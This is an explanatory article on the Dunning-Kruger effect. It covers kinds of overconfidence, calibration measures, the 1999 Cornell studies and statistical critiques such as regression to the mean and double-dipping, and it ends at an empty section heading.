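# The Dunning-Kruger effect and whether expertise in one field protects against overconfidence in others

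## What is overconfidence, and how is it measured?

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that people with the lowest scores on a test of some skill tend to overestimate their scores the most. David Dunning and Justin Kruger reported it in 1999 and argued that the skill poor performers lack is the same one they would need to notice their mistakes. Psychologists still dispute how much of the pattern this explains. In everyday speech, the name also covers experts who are confident about subjects outside their field, such as a surgeon with firm views on monetary policy. Whether expertise in one field makes people better or worse judges of their reliability in others is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

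Both topics depend on the word "overconfidence", which psychologists have used for at least three different things.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Researchers usually divide overconfidence into three kinds, following Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student believes she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself higher among other people than one's results warrant, as when a student thinks he came top of a class in which half the others beat him. Overprecision is being more certain of a belief than its accuracy warrants. To test for it, researchers might ask people for a range that they feel 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. Over many such questions, about 90% of the ranges should contain the true answer. In the studies that Moore and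 Healy reviewed, fewer than half did.

A person can show one of these without the others. Suppose the student who scored three guesses that she got five and that her classmates averaged six, when they actually averaged one. She has overestimated her own score by two points but underplaced herself, because she beat the class average by two and believes she trailed it by one. Overprecision can also occur without the other two. For example, a student who feels sure he failed but actually passed is overprecise, even though he underestimated himself.

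Moore and Healy measured all three at once. They had 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, at three levels of difficulty. After each quiz, participants estimated the probability of each possible score from 0 to 10, once for themselves and once for a randomly chosen earlier participant. The payment rule made honest guesses the most profitable.

| Quiz | Average score | Score people thought they got | Overestimation | Overplacement |
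|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but also wrongly thought that others had beaten them. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed but were small, with people underestimating their scores by a fifth of a question. Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. Participants were about 90% confident in ranges that contained the true score 73% of the time.

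Moore and Healy explain the reversal without appealing to vanity. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they rely partly on what they expected beforehand, and more so when guessing about others. Take someone who expects to score five and gets one on a very hard quiz. Sensing vaguely that it went badly, he guesses two for himself and, with even less to go on, three for the others. He has now overestimated his score and underplaced himself. Had he scored nine on an easy quiz, he might have guessed eight for himself and seven for the others. This pattern is related to regression to the mean, the statistical tendency that critics of the Dunning-Kruger effect invoke. Moore and Healy admit that their explanation does not account for overprecision.

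Measured overplacement also depends on how researchers ask about it. In 2005 Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini let groups vote on whether a bonus should go to the top half on a knowledge test or to the winners of a die roll. With a hard test and real money, most people chose the die, which looked like underplacement. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, repeated the experiment online, and nearly three-quarters of the participants chose the test. Some of them said they wanted to control the outcome. A person can choose the test for that reason and still judge the competition accurately, so these votes are a poor substitute for asking people directly what they and others scored.

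### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Research on experts relies heavily on a simpler method. Researchers ask people for answers or predictions, along with the probability that each is right, and later count how many were right. Calibration is the match between the stated probabilities and the share that were right. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), defines a person as well calibrated if, over the long run, 80% of the statements she calls 80% likely are true, and likewise for every other probability.

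Suppose someone answers 100 questions and says each time that she is 80% sure. If she gets 80 right, her confidence matches her accuracy. If she gets 62 right, she is overconfident by 18 percentage points, and if she gets 95 right, she is underconfident by 15. A single wrong answer doesn't show overconfidence, since she expects to be wrong one time in five. Luck also affects the score. If she were perfectly calibrated, luck would typically shift her score by about four answers in 100, so it is very unlikely to explain an 18-point gap. Over ten questions, luck would typically shift the share of right answers by 13 points, so a gap of that size would mean little. Researchers often reduce the effect of luck by pooling many people's answers, but Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that the pooled figure can hide large differences between individuals.

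In early laboratory studies, people were overconfident. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) reported that when people said they were 70% sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question, they were typically right about 60% of the time, and when they said 90%, they were right about 75% of the time. Answers that people called absolutely certain were wrong about 20% of the time, yet people were willing to bet money on them. Weather forecasters, who attach probabilities to their predictions daily, did much better in the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues collected.

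A calibration gap does not fit neatly into any one of the three types of overconfidence. If a person is 95% sure of her answers to many questions like whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, but gets only 80% of them right, she both overestimates how well she is doing and is too certain of her beliefs. Moore and Healy point out that overestimation and overprecision are the same thing on questions of this type, which roughly three-quarters of the studies of overestimation used. The gap shows only that confidence exceeded accuracy.

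A person can also be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing. If it rains on half of all days in a town, a forecaster who says "50% chance of rain" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are useless. He lacks discrimination, the ability to be more confident when he is right than when he is wrong. Conversely, someone who says 99% for every answer she gets right and 85% for every answer she gets wrong has perfect discrimination but is still badly overconfident about her mistakes.

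The Brier score, which dates from 1950, combines the two abilities in one number. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. A more cautious 60% forecast scores 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry, so the bolder forecast is better by 0.12 when it rains and worse by 0.28 when it doesn't.

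Suppose the forecaster who always says 50% and a second forecaster both predict rain for ten days, five of which are wet. He scores 0.25 every day, so his average is 0.25. The second forecaster says 90% on five days, four of which are wet, and 10% on the other five, one of which is wet. Eight of her forecasts score 0.01 and two score 0.81, for an average of 0.17. She is less well calibrated than he is, because it rained on 80% of the days when she said 90% and 20% of the days when she said 10%, but she still gets the better, lower score.

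The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take the score apart, and Lichtenstein and colleagues set out the method. In the two-outcome form used here it reads:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, and for an event that happens half the time it is 0.25. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of forecasts that came true, which for the rival is 0.1² = 0.01. Resolution, which reflects discrimination, is the average squared gap between the share that came true in each group of forecasts and the overall rate. For her it is 0.3² = 0.09. Her score is therefore 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.17, while his is 0.25 because his other two terms are zero. A study that reports only Brier scores may show that experts beat laypeople without showing that experts know their limits,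 because their whole advantage could come from resolution. Calibration error also can't show whether someone was too confident or too cautious, because the gap is squared. To learn that, a researcher has to compare average confidence with the share of right answers.

### The hard-easy effect

That gap tends to be large and positive on hard sets of questions and to shrink or turn negative on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) place the crossover near 75% correct for questions with two possible answers. People look overconfident below that level and underconfident above it.

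People tend to look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. For a long time, researchers looked for a psychological cause of this hard-easy effect, such as a failure to notice how hard a question is. Juslin and colleagues argued that much of the effect comes from how it is measured. On a question with two options, confidence runs from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. Someone who guesses every answer will get about half right and cannot report less than 50%, so any error in using the scale makes them look overconfident, while someone who gets everything right can only err toward underconfidence. The share of correct answers is also used twice, to measure how easy the test is and to calculate overconfidence. A few lucky guesses therefore make the test look easier and the person look less overconfident by the same amount.

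Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, put the second point in a line of algebra. Write *d* for the share correct on a test, *f* for average confidence, and *f* − *d* for overconfidence. Then, across a series of tests,

cov(*d*, *f* − *d*) = cov(*d*, *f*) − var(*d*)

A negative value is called the hard-easy effect, and the value must be negative whenever confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Merkle showed that almost any realistic test meets this condition, whether the person taking it is perfectly calibrated on every question or is an undergraduate who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes without thinking about the questions. Merkle concluded that the presence of the effect cannot be used to distinguish a good judge from a terrible one. Its size can still be informative, because the perfect judge's effect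 comes entirely from luck and fades as the tests get longer, while the careless student's does not fade.

In data from their own laboratory, Juslin and colleagues found that overconfidence fell by about six points for every ten-point rise in accuracy. After they corrected for two artefacts, the ends of the scale and the use of accuracy to calculate overconfidence, the fall was two points and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

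They also found that the choice of questions matters. Quiz writers like surprising facts, and a question such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia (an example from Lichtenstein and colleagues) misleads people because it defeats reasoning that usually works. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 question sets that researchers had put together in the ordinary way with 35 drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. Average confidence was 73% in both, but accuracy was 64% on the ordinary sets and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was nine points on the ordinary sets and one on the random ones. Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin had objected to earlier results of this sort on the grounds that randomly drawn questions are easier. Difficulty explains some of the difference, but not all of it. Among hard sets with the same accuracy, 65%, overconfidence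 was still ten points on the ordinary sets and five on the random ones.

Comparing one person's overconfidence in two subjects can mislead, because overconfidence tends to rise with the difficulty of the questions. Suppose a physicist answers two-choice physics questions with 79% confidence and gets 85% right, then answers history questions with 64% confidence and gets 55% right. She is six points underconfident in physics and nine points overconfident in history. The difference in difficulty alone could produce this gap, even if she judges her own knowledge equally well in both subjects. The trend line that Juslin and colleagues fitted to randomly drawn questions gives almost exactly the same underconfidence and overconfidence for ordinary people on tests of those two difficulties, with no change of subject and no expertise involved. Questions outside one's field are nearly always harder,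 so anybody would show some extra overconfidence there.

A researcher can get around this by matching the two sets of questions for difficulty, or by giving both sets to non-experts as well and checking whether the experts' gap grows more. Drawing the questions at random from a defined population removes the trick questions. Whatever causes the physicist's nine-point gap in history, anyone who acts on her historical opinions gets answers that are less reliable than she thinks. The corrections matter for judging whether her expertise contributed to the gap.

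Difficulty has the opposite effect on overplacement. Moore and Healy cite an experiment in which the average participant saw only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. An expert answering questions outside her field could overestimate how many she got right while wrongly supposing that most people would have done better.

### Two questions and the evidence each needs

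Researchers can test whether weak performers overestimate themselves more than strong ones by giving many people the same test and asking them to guess their results. They then compare the errors in the lowest scorers' guesses with the errors in the highest scorers' guesses. None of the participants has to be an expert in anything. Because each person is tested in only one subject, researchers can't tell from the results how accurately strong performers would judge themselves in a subject where they are weak.

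To test whether expertise in one field protects against overconfidence in others, researchers need to measure the same people in at least two subjects, one inside their field and one outside it. They also need non-experts who answer the outside questions equally well, so that difficulty is the same for both groups. If the non-experts are nine points overconfident on those questions and the experts only three, expertise seems to protect, perhaps because years of being proved wrong teach a caution that carries over to new subjects. If the experts are also nine points overconfident, expertise makes no difference. If they are fifteen points overconfident, it seems to do harm, perhaps because they bring along confidence they earned in their own field.

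Even a clean result of this kind would be open to dispute, because people do not become experts at random. *Individual Differences in Overconfidence* presents evidence that people differ in "core overconfidence", a tendency that is stable over time. If that is right, a profession might attract unusually cautious or overconfident people, so its members would differ from everyone else even before their training. To separate the effects of selection and training, a researcher would have to test the same people before and after they became experts.

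## What did Kruger and Dunning find in 1999?

Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) describes four studies in which Cornell University undergraduates took a test of some skill and then judged how well they had done. Dunning was a psychology professor there, and Kruger was a graduate student who had asked to work with him. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning said the idea came partly from students who came to his office to explain that the answers he had marked as correct were wrong.

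The students gave most of their estimates as percentiles, where 0 meant the very bottom, 50 exactly average and 99 the very top. Kruger and Dunning sorted the students by actual score into four groups, or quartiles, and compared each group's average estimate with its average result. The lowest quarter of any group averages roughly the 12th percentile, so the open question was where students in the bottom quartile would place themselves.

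### The four tests

The humour study used 30 jokes, some of them by Woody Allen. Eight professional comedians rated the jokes from 1 to 11. Kruger and Dunning dropped one comedian, whose ratings were unrelated to the others', and averaged the remaining seven. A riddle about what is as big as a man but weighs nothing (his shadow) got 1.3, and the best joke got 9.6. The 65 students rated the same jokes and were scored on how closely their ratings matched the comedians'. The 16 students in the bottom quartile put their ability to recognise what is funny at the 58th percentile. One could object that the test only measured agreement with seven comedians, and that having different tastes is not a mistake. Kruger and Dunning accepted that humour has no clear standard, and for the other studies they chose subjects with right answers.

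To test logic, Kruger and Dunning gave 45 students 20 questions from a guide to the American law school entrance exam. As a group, the students estimated their scores accurately, guessing 13.3 correct answers on average and getting 12.9. But they overrated themselves relative to their classmates, placing their results at the 61st percentile on average. The 11 students in the bottom quartile overestimated both their rank and their scores. On average, they thought they had answered 14.2 questions correctly and had answered 9.6, an overestimate of nearly 50%.

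In the grammar study, 84 students read 20 sentences, each with a part underlined, and either marked the underlined words as correct or chose a better wording. Their guesses about their scores followed their real scores much more closely than in the logic study, with a correlation of 0.54, but the bottom quartile still guessed 3.7 questions too high.

The card study gave 140 students ten versions of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. Students must say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A, which needs an odd number on its back, and 4, which breaks the rule if it has a vowel on its back. Many people want to turn over the 7, but nothing on its back could break the rule. Someone who makes this mistake on one version will probably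 make it on all ten. The 37 students in the bottom quartile solved an average of 0.3 problems but thought they had solved 5.5.

Except in the humour study, students ranked both their general ability in the subject and their performance on the test they had just taken.

| Study and group | Actual percentile | Estimate of own ability | Estimate of own test rank | Score they guessed | Actual score |
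|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, bottom quartile | 12 | 58 | – | – | – |
| Logic, bottom quartile | 12 | 68 | 62 | 14.2 | 9.6 of 20 |
| Logic, top quartile | 86 | 74 | 68 | 14.0 | 16.9 of 20 |
| Grammar, bottom quartile | 10 | 67 | 61 | 12.9 | 9.2 of 20 |
| Grammar, top quartile | 89 | 72 | 70 | 16.9 | 16.4 of 20 |
| Cards, bottom quartile | 13 | 55 | 53 | 5.5 | 0.3 of 10 |
| Cards, top quartile | 90 | 76 | 79 | 8.9 | 10 of 10 |

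People usually quote the finding that students at the 12th percentile put themselves at the 62nd, which matches the simple average of the four ability ratings. These students rated their test performance a little lower. Top scorers ranked themselves too low in all four studies, by 11 to 19 percentile points on the three tests with right answers.

Kruger and Dunning studied small groups of students at Cornell, a selective university, and by "incompetent" they meant only less competent than the other participants. Someone in the bottom quartile of Cornell students might reason as well as most adults. She would still be wrong about her rank, because she was asked to compare herself with other students.

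### The dual-burden account

Kruger and Dunning attributed the pattern to what they called a dual burden. Writing a grammatical sentence requires knowing the rules of grammar, and so does noticing that a sentence breaks them. Someone who doesn't know the rules makes mistakes, checks her work against the same faulty knowledge and finds nothing wrong. People generally pick the answer that looks best to them, so they assume they did well unless something strikes them as wrong. Kruger and Dunning claimed that in subjects like grammar, metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking, depends on the skill itself.

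The paper opens with McArthur Wheeler, who robbed two Pittsburgh banks in 1995 without a disguise because he believed lemon juice on his face made him invisible to the cameras. Kruger and Dunning also compare their low scorers to patients with anosognosia, whose brain damage leaves them paralysed and unable to recognise their paralysis.

Kruger and Dunning asked why the weak students had not discovered their weakness after years of getting marks for grammar and reasoning. They suggested that people seldom hear criticism to their face, and that failure is easier to explain away than success. Success takes skill, effort and perhaps some luck, while a lack of any one of them is enough for failure, so a person who fails can always blame effort or luck instead of skill. Kruger and Dunning cited earlier research for this but did not test it.

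Kruger and Dunning tested two further consequences of their account. If low scorers lack the knowledge needed to recognise good work, they should misjudge other people's work too. And if someone teaches them the skill, they should be able to see their old mistakes.

### Marking other students' papers

Four to six weeks after the grammar test, all 17 students from the bottom quartile and all 19 from the top returned to the laboratory, and each judged how many answers were correct on five other students' tests. The bottom group was less accurate. Its marks had an average correlation of 0.37 with the true scores, against 0.66 for the top group, and were off by about 3.5 questions per test, against 1.8. With only 36 people, the difference in correlations barely reached statistical significance, so it is some evidence for the account, but not much. The correlation of 0.37 also means that the weak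 students could still tell good papers from bad ones to some extent.

The students then looked at their own tests again and ranked themselves a second time. The researchers had told them that the five papers reflected the range of scores in the whole group, so a weak student had a chance to see that others had done better. According to Dunning's 2011 research review, *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, the bottom group's estimate of their test rank rose from 60.5 to 65.4 and their estimate of their grammar ability fell from 66.8 to 63.2, but neither change was statistically significant. Kruger and Dunning took this to mean that low scorers cannot learn about themselves by watching others. Seventeen people are too few to establish that nothing changed, but there was no large correction.

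Top scorers did revise their estimates after seeing other students' papers. They raised their estimated percentile rank on the test from 69.5 to 79.7, closer to their actual rank of 89. Kruger and Dunning had predicted this because they thought top scorers underestimated their rank through the false-consensus effect, the tendency to assume that other people think and answer as one does. A student who finds the questions easy assumes that everyone did. She knows her own score but not how unusual it is. Seeing some ordinary papers should therefore raise her estimate of her rank but not of her score, and that is what happened.

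The explanation fits the grammar study better than the logic study, where top scorers also misjudged their own scores, guessing 14.0 when they had got 16.9. In his review, Dunning described a later attempt to separate the two errors. He and his colleagues estimated how much weight students gave to their guesses about their own score and the average student's score when they ranked themselves. Then they replaced each guess with the true figure and recalculated the ranking. Top scorers had placed themselves 14 percentile points too low. Knowing their own score would have reduced this to 9 points, and knowing the average score would have reduced it to 8, so the two errors mattered about equally. Bottom scorers had placed themselves 45 points too high. Knowing their own score would have cut that to 15, but knowing the average score would have raised it to 50, because they had overrated the other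 students too.

### The ten-minute lesson

After the card test, a randomly chosen half of the 140 students spent about ten minutes on a packet that explained how to solve such problems. The others spent the time on an unrelated task. Everyone then went through their own test and said which answers they thought were right.

Among bottom-quartile students, those who had read the packet judged an average of 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, almost as many as the top scorers. Those who hadn't read it judged 3.5 accurately. The 19 trained students also lowered their estimate of how many problems they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, which was nearly right. They lowered their estimate of their test rank from the 51st percentile to the 32nd and of their logical ability from the 55th to the 44th, but both were still far too high for people at about the 13th percentile. The 18 untrained students kept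 their percentile estimates where they were and raised their estimate of problems solved from 5.8 to 6.3.

Because the lesson was assigned at random, it must have caused the change. This supports the idea that people who learn the rule can see which of their answers were wrong, as the dual-burden account predicts. The result is hard to explain if low scorers are only flattering themselves, since these students readily lowered their self-ratings once they could see their mistakes.

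It's less clear how much the training result explains why low scorers overestimate themselves in general. The card puzzles all depend on one rule, so the training packet came close to being an answer key, which would correct anybody's estimate. Even the top scorers raised their estimates of their test rank, from the 78th percentile to the 87th, after reading that their method was right. Grammar has hundreds of rules, so ten minutes of teaching would not have had the same effect there. The result also doesn't show that weak students are worse at monitoring their own thinking, as opposed to knowing less. Researchers have since tried to test the two separately.

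Kruger and Dunning tried to close this gap with a statistical analysis. They reported that students who marked their own tests less accurately overestimated themselves more, even after allowing for their test scores. But for the bottom quartile, marking accuracy and overestimation of the test score are almost the same measure. A student who got all ten questions wrong marks her test accurately only by calling every answer wrong, so the number she marks accurately is ten minus the number she thinks she got right. The analysis is more convincing for students' estimates of their percentile rank, which don't follow from the marking in this way.

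Kruger and Dunning also used the lesson to answer an objection they had anticipated, that their pattern came from regression to the mean. Someone with a very low score has little room to underestimate it, and self-ratings track results only loosely, so some overestimation at the bottom is inevitable. They replied that regression could not explain why a lesson changed the estimates, or why the bottom quartile's errors were nearly four times as large as the top quartile's. Their critics answer that regression would produce larger errors at the bottom if people generally rate themselves above average, as these students did.

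Dunning later went back to the same card data and picked out the students who had approached all ten problems in exactly the same way. Twenty-eight of them got every answer right and thought, on average, that they had solved 8.9 problems. Eight got every answer wrong and thought they had solved 8.3. These eight had applied a wrong rule consistently, which to them looked much like knowing the answer. Eight is a tiny number, but Dunning reports that across the sample confidence followed consistency more closely than it followed accuracy.

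### Where the authors did not expect the pattern

Kruger and Dunning thought people could sometimes see their own weaknesses. They doubted, for example, that many of their readers would challenge Michael Jordan to a game of basketball. Their account applies to skills such as grammar and logic, where a person who understands the rules can by definition perform well. Understanding basketball is not enough to play it well. Many coaches understand the game thoroughly but cannot dunk, and they know it. Dunning likewise told Nautilus that he knows he is bad at golf because he can watch the ball fly off into the trees.

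People also have to know enough to come up with an answer that seems reasonable to them before they can overestimate themselves. Most people realise that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine, and they tend, if anything, to rank themselves below others on such tasks. Dunning contrasts heart surgery, which hardly anyone would volunteer to perform on a friend, with managing a football team, which many fans believe they could do better than the manager. By this reasoning, the pattern should be strongest on subjects that everyone knows a little about, such as politics and most social questions, though the 1999 studies did not test these.

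The account applies only to people with some minimum of knowledge, which also makes it harder to refute. Other researchers found that people ranked themselves low on difficult trivia quizzes, and that the best performers misjudged their rank more than the worst did. Dunning replied that the participants may have known too little to think their answers reasonable. That may be true, but nobody had set beforehand how much knowledge is enough.

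Kruger and Dunning acknowledged other causes of inflated self-ratings, including vanity, selective memory and people's habit of defining a skill by whatever they are good at. Students outside the bottom quartile also ranked themselves too high, by just over six percentile points on average, which Kruger and Dunning said their account could not explain.

### Popular versions

Kruger and Dunning explain in a footnote that their claim is about people who lack skill in a particular subject, and that they make no claim about how the same people would do in any other. A student at the bottom of the grammar test, for example, could have been an excellent logician. They did not measure anyone's intelligence, although the popular version of the effect is that stupid people are too stupid to know that they are stupid. Scientific American's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Isn’t What You Think It Is* quotes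 the comedian John Cleese saying roughly this, in order to correct him.

Dunning has tried to correct this misreading. He told Nautilus that the effect concerns everybody, because everybody is incompetent at something, and that his biggest regret is its use as an insult. He and Kruger did not name the effect. According to Dunning, someone on the internet did so years later and then started a Wikipedia page.

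Kruger and Dunning's data do not support the common belief that the ignorant are more confident than the knowledgeable, though their paper may have encouraged it by quoting with approval Darwin's remark that "ignorance more frequently begets confidence than does knowledge". In logic, grammar and the card puzzles, the bottom quartile ranked itself below the top quartile on both questions, as the table shows. In the humour study, people with better scores also tended to rate themselves higher. But the gap in self-ratings was much smaller than the gap in results. The nearest thing to an exception is that the bottom quartile thought they had answered 14.2 logic questions correctly and the top quartile 14.0, which is effectively a tie.

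The opposite mistake, that the whole effect has been shown to be false, has spread along with the statistical criticism. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, points out that low scorers misjudge themselves whatever the cause, and that the dispute is over why. He is right, and a student who expects a B and gets a D has the same problem either way. But what we can infer about people in general depends on the cause, and the dual-burden account is a claim about the cause.

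Kruger and Dunning's graphs have four points along the bottom, one for each quartile, with a steep line for students' actual standing and a much flatter one for their estimates. The paper does not contain the curve that most people associate with the effect, in which confidence rises steeply to a peak among beginners ("Mount Stupid"), falls into a "Valley of Despair" and then climbs slowly as they become experts. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, call that figure fictional and the mountain an artistic invention. Everyone in a graph took the same test at the same time, so it cannot show how a person's confidence changes as she learns. That requires following beginners over time. The closest the 1999 paper comes is the ten-minute lesson, which made the weakest students think less of their performance, although they were judging a test they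 had already taken and not how they would do on the next one.

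## How much of the pattern can statistics alone produce?

A graph much like Kruger and Dunning's will appear whenever people's self-ratings correlate only weakly with their results and most people rate themselves fairly highly, even if everyone is equally good at judging their own work. Krueger (not the Kruger of the 1999 paper) and Mueller argued this in *Unskilled, unaware, or both* (2002), and researchers have been refining or disputing the argument ever since.

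### A worked example

When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one are, on average, less extreme on the other. This is called regression to the mean. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware* (Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues, 2022) cites a meta-analysis of 41 studies in which people's estimates of their own intelligence correlated 0.33 with their test results. If the estimates were spread out as widely as the test scores, people with an IQ of 70 would guess about 90 on average, and people with an IQ of 130 would guess about 110. The weak correlation alone would make the low scorers overestimate their IQ by about 20 points and the high scorers underestimate theirs by the same amount.

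The better-than-average effect is people's tendency to rate themselves above the middle of their group. *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) mentions a survey at one company in which 42% of the engineers put their own work in the top 5%.

To see what the two do together, imagine a class in which every student follows the same rule:

self-placement = 62 + 0.2 × (true percentile − 50)

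The 62 is the percentile an exactly average student gives herself. The 0.2 means that a student whose actual standing is ten percentile points higher than another's rates herself only two points higher. The table compares this class with one in which the average student correctly rates herself at 50.

| Quartile | True percentile | Guess if the average student says 50 | Error | Guess if the average student says 62 | Error |
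|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 42.5 | +30 | 54.5 | +42 |
| Second | 37.5 | 47.5 | +10 | 59.5 | +22 |
| Third | 62.5 | 52.5 | −10 | 64.5 | +2 |
| Top | 87.5 | 57.5 | −30 | 69.5 | −18 |

Regression alone produces errors of the same size at both ends, so Kruger and Dunning thought it could not explain their lopsided results. But if everyone also rates themselves 12 points higher, the error at the bottom grows by 12 and the error at the top shrinks by 12. On the three 1999 tests with right answers, the bottom quartile overestimated its test rank by 40 to 51 points and the top quartile underestimated its own by 11 to 19. If the average student in the example rated themselves 68 instead of 62, the errors would be 48 and 12, about as lopsided as the real ones.

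The match is less impressive than it looks, since a line with two adjustable numbers can pass through any two points. It shows that the 1999 graphs fit both explanations, so we can't use them to decide which is right. The effect of the ten-minute lesson still supports Kruger and Dunning's explanation, since regression can't account for it.

The least skilled people can appear to overestimate themselves even when self-ratings are random. In an article republished by Fortune, the mathematician Eric Gaze (2023) describes how he and his colleagues gave 1,154 imaginary people random test scores and random self-ratings from 1 to 100. Self-ratings averaged about 50 in every quarter of the test scores, so the bottom quarter, whose scores averaged 12.5, appeared to overestimate itself by 37.5 points. Ed Nuhfer and colleagues had published similar simulations in 2016 and 2017. According to an article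 from McGill University, the psychologist Patrick McKnight was teaching the effect to his students and changed his mind after reproducing Nuhfer's results in different software.

Random numbers do not reproduce the whole 1999 graph. In such a simulation, the top quarter also misjudges its own percentile by 37.5 points, about twice as much as the top students at Cornell did. Ackerman, Beier and Bowen ran a more realistic version in 2002, which the blog post *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* describes. They simulated 500 people whose self-ratings correlated 0.19 with their scores. The bottom quarter scored 1.22 standard deviations below average and rated itself 0.21 below.

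Dunning replied in his 2011 review that calling the pattern regression only renames it and doesn't explain why people's ratings follow their results so loosely. He has a point. If self-ratings were the truth plus random error, too high as often as too low, the errors within the bottom quartile would cancel out and its average rating would be right. Something must pull the ratings toward the middle or push the scores away from it. It could be luck on the test, or a scale that stops at 0 and 100. Or people may know little about their own standing and fall back on a general impression that they are fairly good, much as Moore and Healy's quiz-takers fell back on what they had expected beforehand. These possibilities have different implications, and researchers have tried to separate them.

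### Using one score twice

Suppose two students are equally good at grammar and both expect to get 12 of 20 questions right. One makes some lucky guesses and gets 14, and the other gets 10. A researcher who sorts them by score puts the unlucky student in a lower group and records that she overestimated herself by two questions. The lucky student goes into a higher group as someone who underestimated himself by two. Luck produced this difference, since both students know grammar, and their own ability, equally well.

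McIntosh and Della Sala call this double-dipping, because the researcher uses one test score both to rank people by ability and to measure how wrong they were about themselves. Bad luck makes a person look less skilled and more overconfident at the same time. Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, worked out how large the distortion is when people predict their scores before a test:

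measured slope = β − (1 + β) × (luck's share of the variation in scores)

Here β is the real change in overconfidence for each extra point of skill, so it is zero if skill and overconfidence are unrelated. Even then, if luck accounts for half of the variation in scores, the researcher will find that overestimation falls by half a point for every extra point scored.

The remedy is to measure skill with a different test. Feld and colleagues asked second-year economics students at Maastricht University to predict their grade, on a scale from 0 to 10, in an exam four weeks away. Students who came within a quarter of a point entered a draw for €20 vouchers. The 67 students with complete records expected 7.07 on average and got 6.45. With the usual method, which relates overestimation to the exam grade itself, overestimation fell by 0.77 points for each extra grade point. The researchers then replaced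 the exam grade with an estimate of what each student's skill would normally earn, based on their first-year average, typically from eight courses. Luck on the day of the exam should be unrelated to grades from at least eight months earlier.

The slope became −0.60, so most of the pattern survived. The fitted equation implies that a student at the 10th percentile of skill was overconfident by about 1.8 grade points and one at the 90th was underconfident by 0.2. The paper gives 1.41 for the weaker student, which does not follow from its equation. Feld and colleagues regard −0.60 as a minimum estimate of the effect's size, because students who were lucky in their first year may have become more confident as a result, which would hide some of it.

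Feld and colleagues' study is small and covers one course, but it shows that double-dipping exaggerates the pattern without creating all of it. It doesn't explain the rest. A slope of −0.60 means that a student who was a full grade point better than another expected, on average, a grade only 0.4 of a point higher. Because Feld and colleagues fitted a straight line, their analysis can't show whether weak students judged themselves less precisely than strong ones or whether the whole class was equally imprecise.

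Krueger and Mueller had also used a second test, fifteen years earlier, and reported that the lopsided errors disappeared once they removed either regression or the better-than-average effect. Feld and colleagues point out that scores on the two versions of each test correlated only 0.17 for the difficult test and 0.56 for the easy one. A test as unreliable as the difficult one hardly measures skill, so researchers who use it will probably find no link between skill and overconfidence even if there is one.

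Kruger and Dunning replied in 2002 that unreliable tests contribute to the pattern but can't account for all of it. Ehrlinger and colleagues, including both of them, tested this on 124 students in a psychology course. On average, students in the bottom quartile on the first exam ranked at the 15th percentile but placed themselves at the 61st. The students' ranks on that exam correlated 0.52 with their ranks on a second one five weeks later, and the team used that correlation to estimate how the students' self-ratings would have compared with their ranks on a perfectly reliable exam. The bottom quartile's overestimate, 49 percentile points on the fitted line, fell by only about five. In marks out of 40, it fell from 8.4 to 7.2.

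Ehrlinger's team related students' estimates to their scores, and dividing by the reliability is the standard correction in that case. Feld and colleagues object that this correction makes the bias worse, which would be true if the team had related students' errors to their scores instead.

The five-point figure is still misleading because it describes students whose real standing was around the 15th percentile, and many students in the bottom quartile were better than that but had a bad day. With a correlation of 0.52, one would expect the same students to average about the 31st percentile on a second exam. They had put their mastery of the course at the 63rd percentile, so by this estimate they overrated it by about 32 points, instead of the 48 points calculated from their first exam. Krueger and Mueller were right that the poorest performers are less deficient than they look, but a large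 error remains, as Kruger and Dunning argued.

*The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* adds that the debate about reliability missed the stronger argument. When a researcher asks a student how many questions she got right on a particular exam, the correct answer is her actual score, even if luck affected it. As long as people are unsure of their scores and guess near the middle, the lowest scorers will overestimate theirs, however reliable the test is.

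### Difficult tests and the ends of the scale

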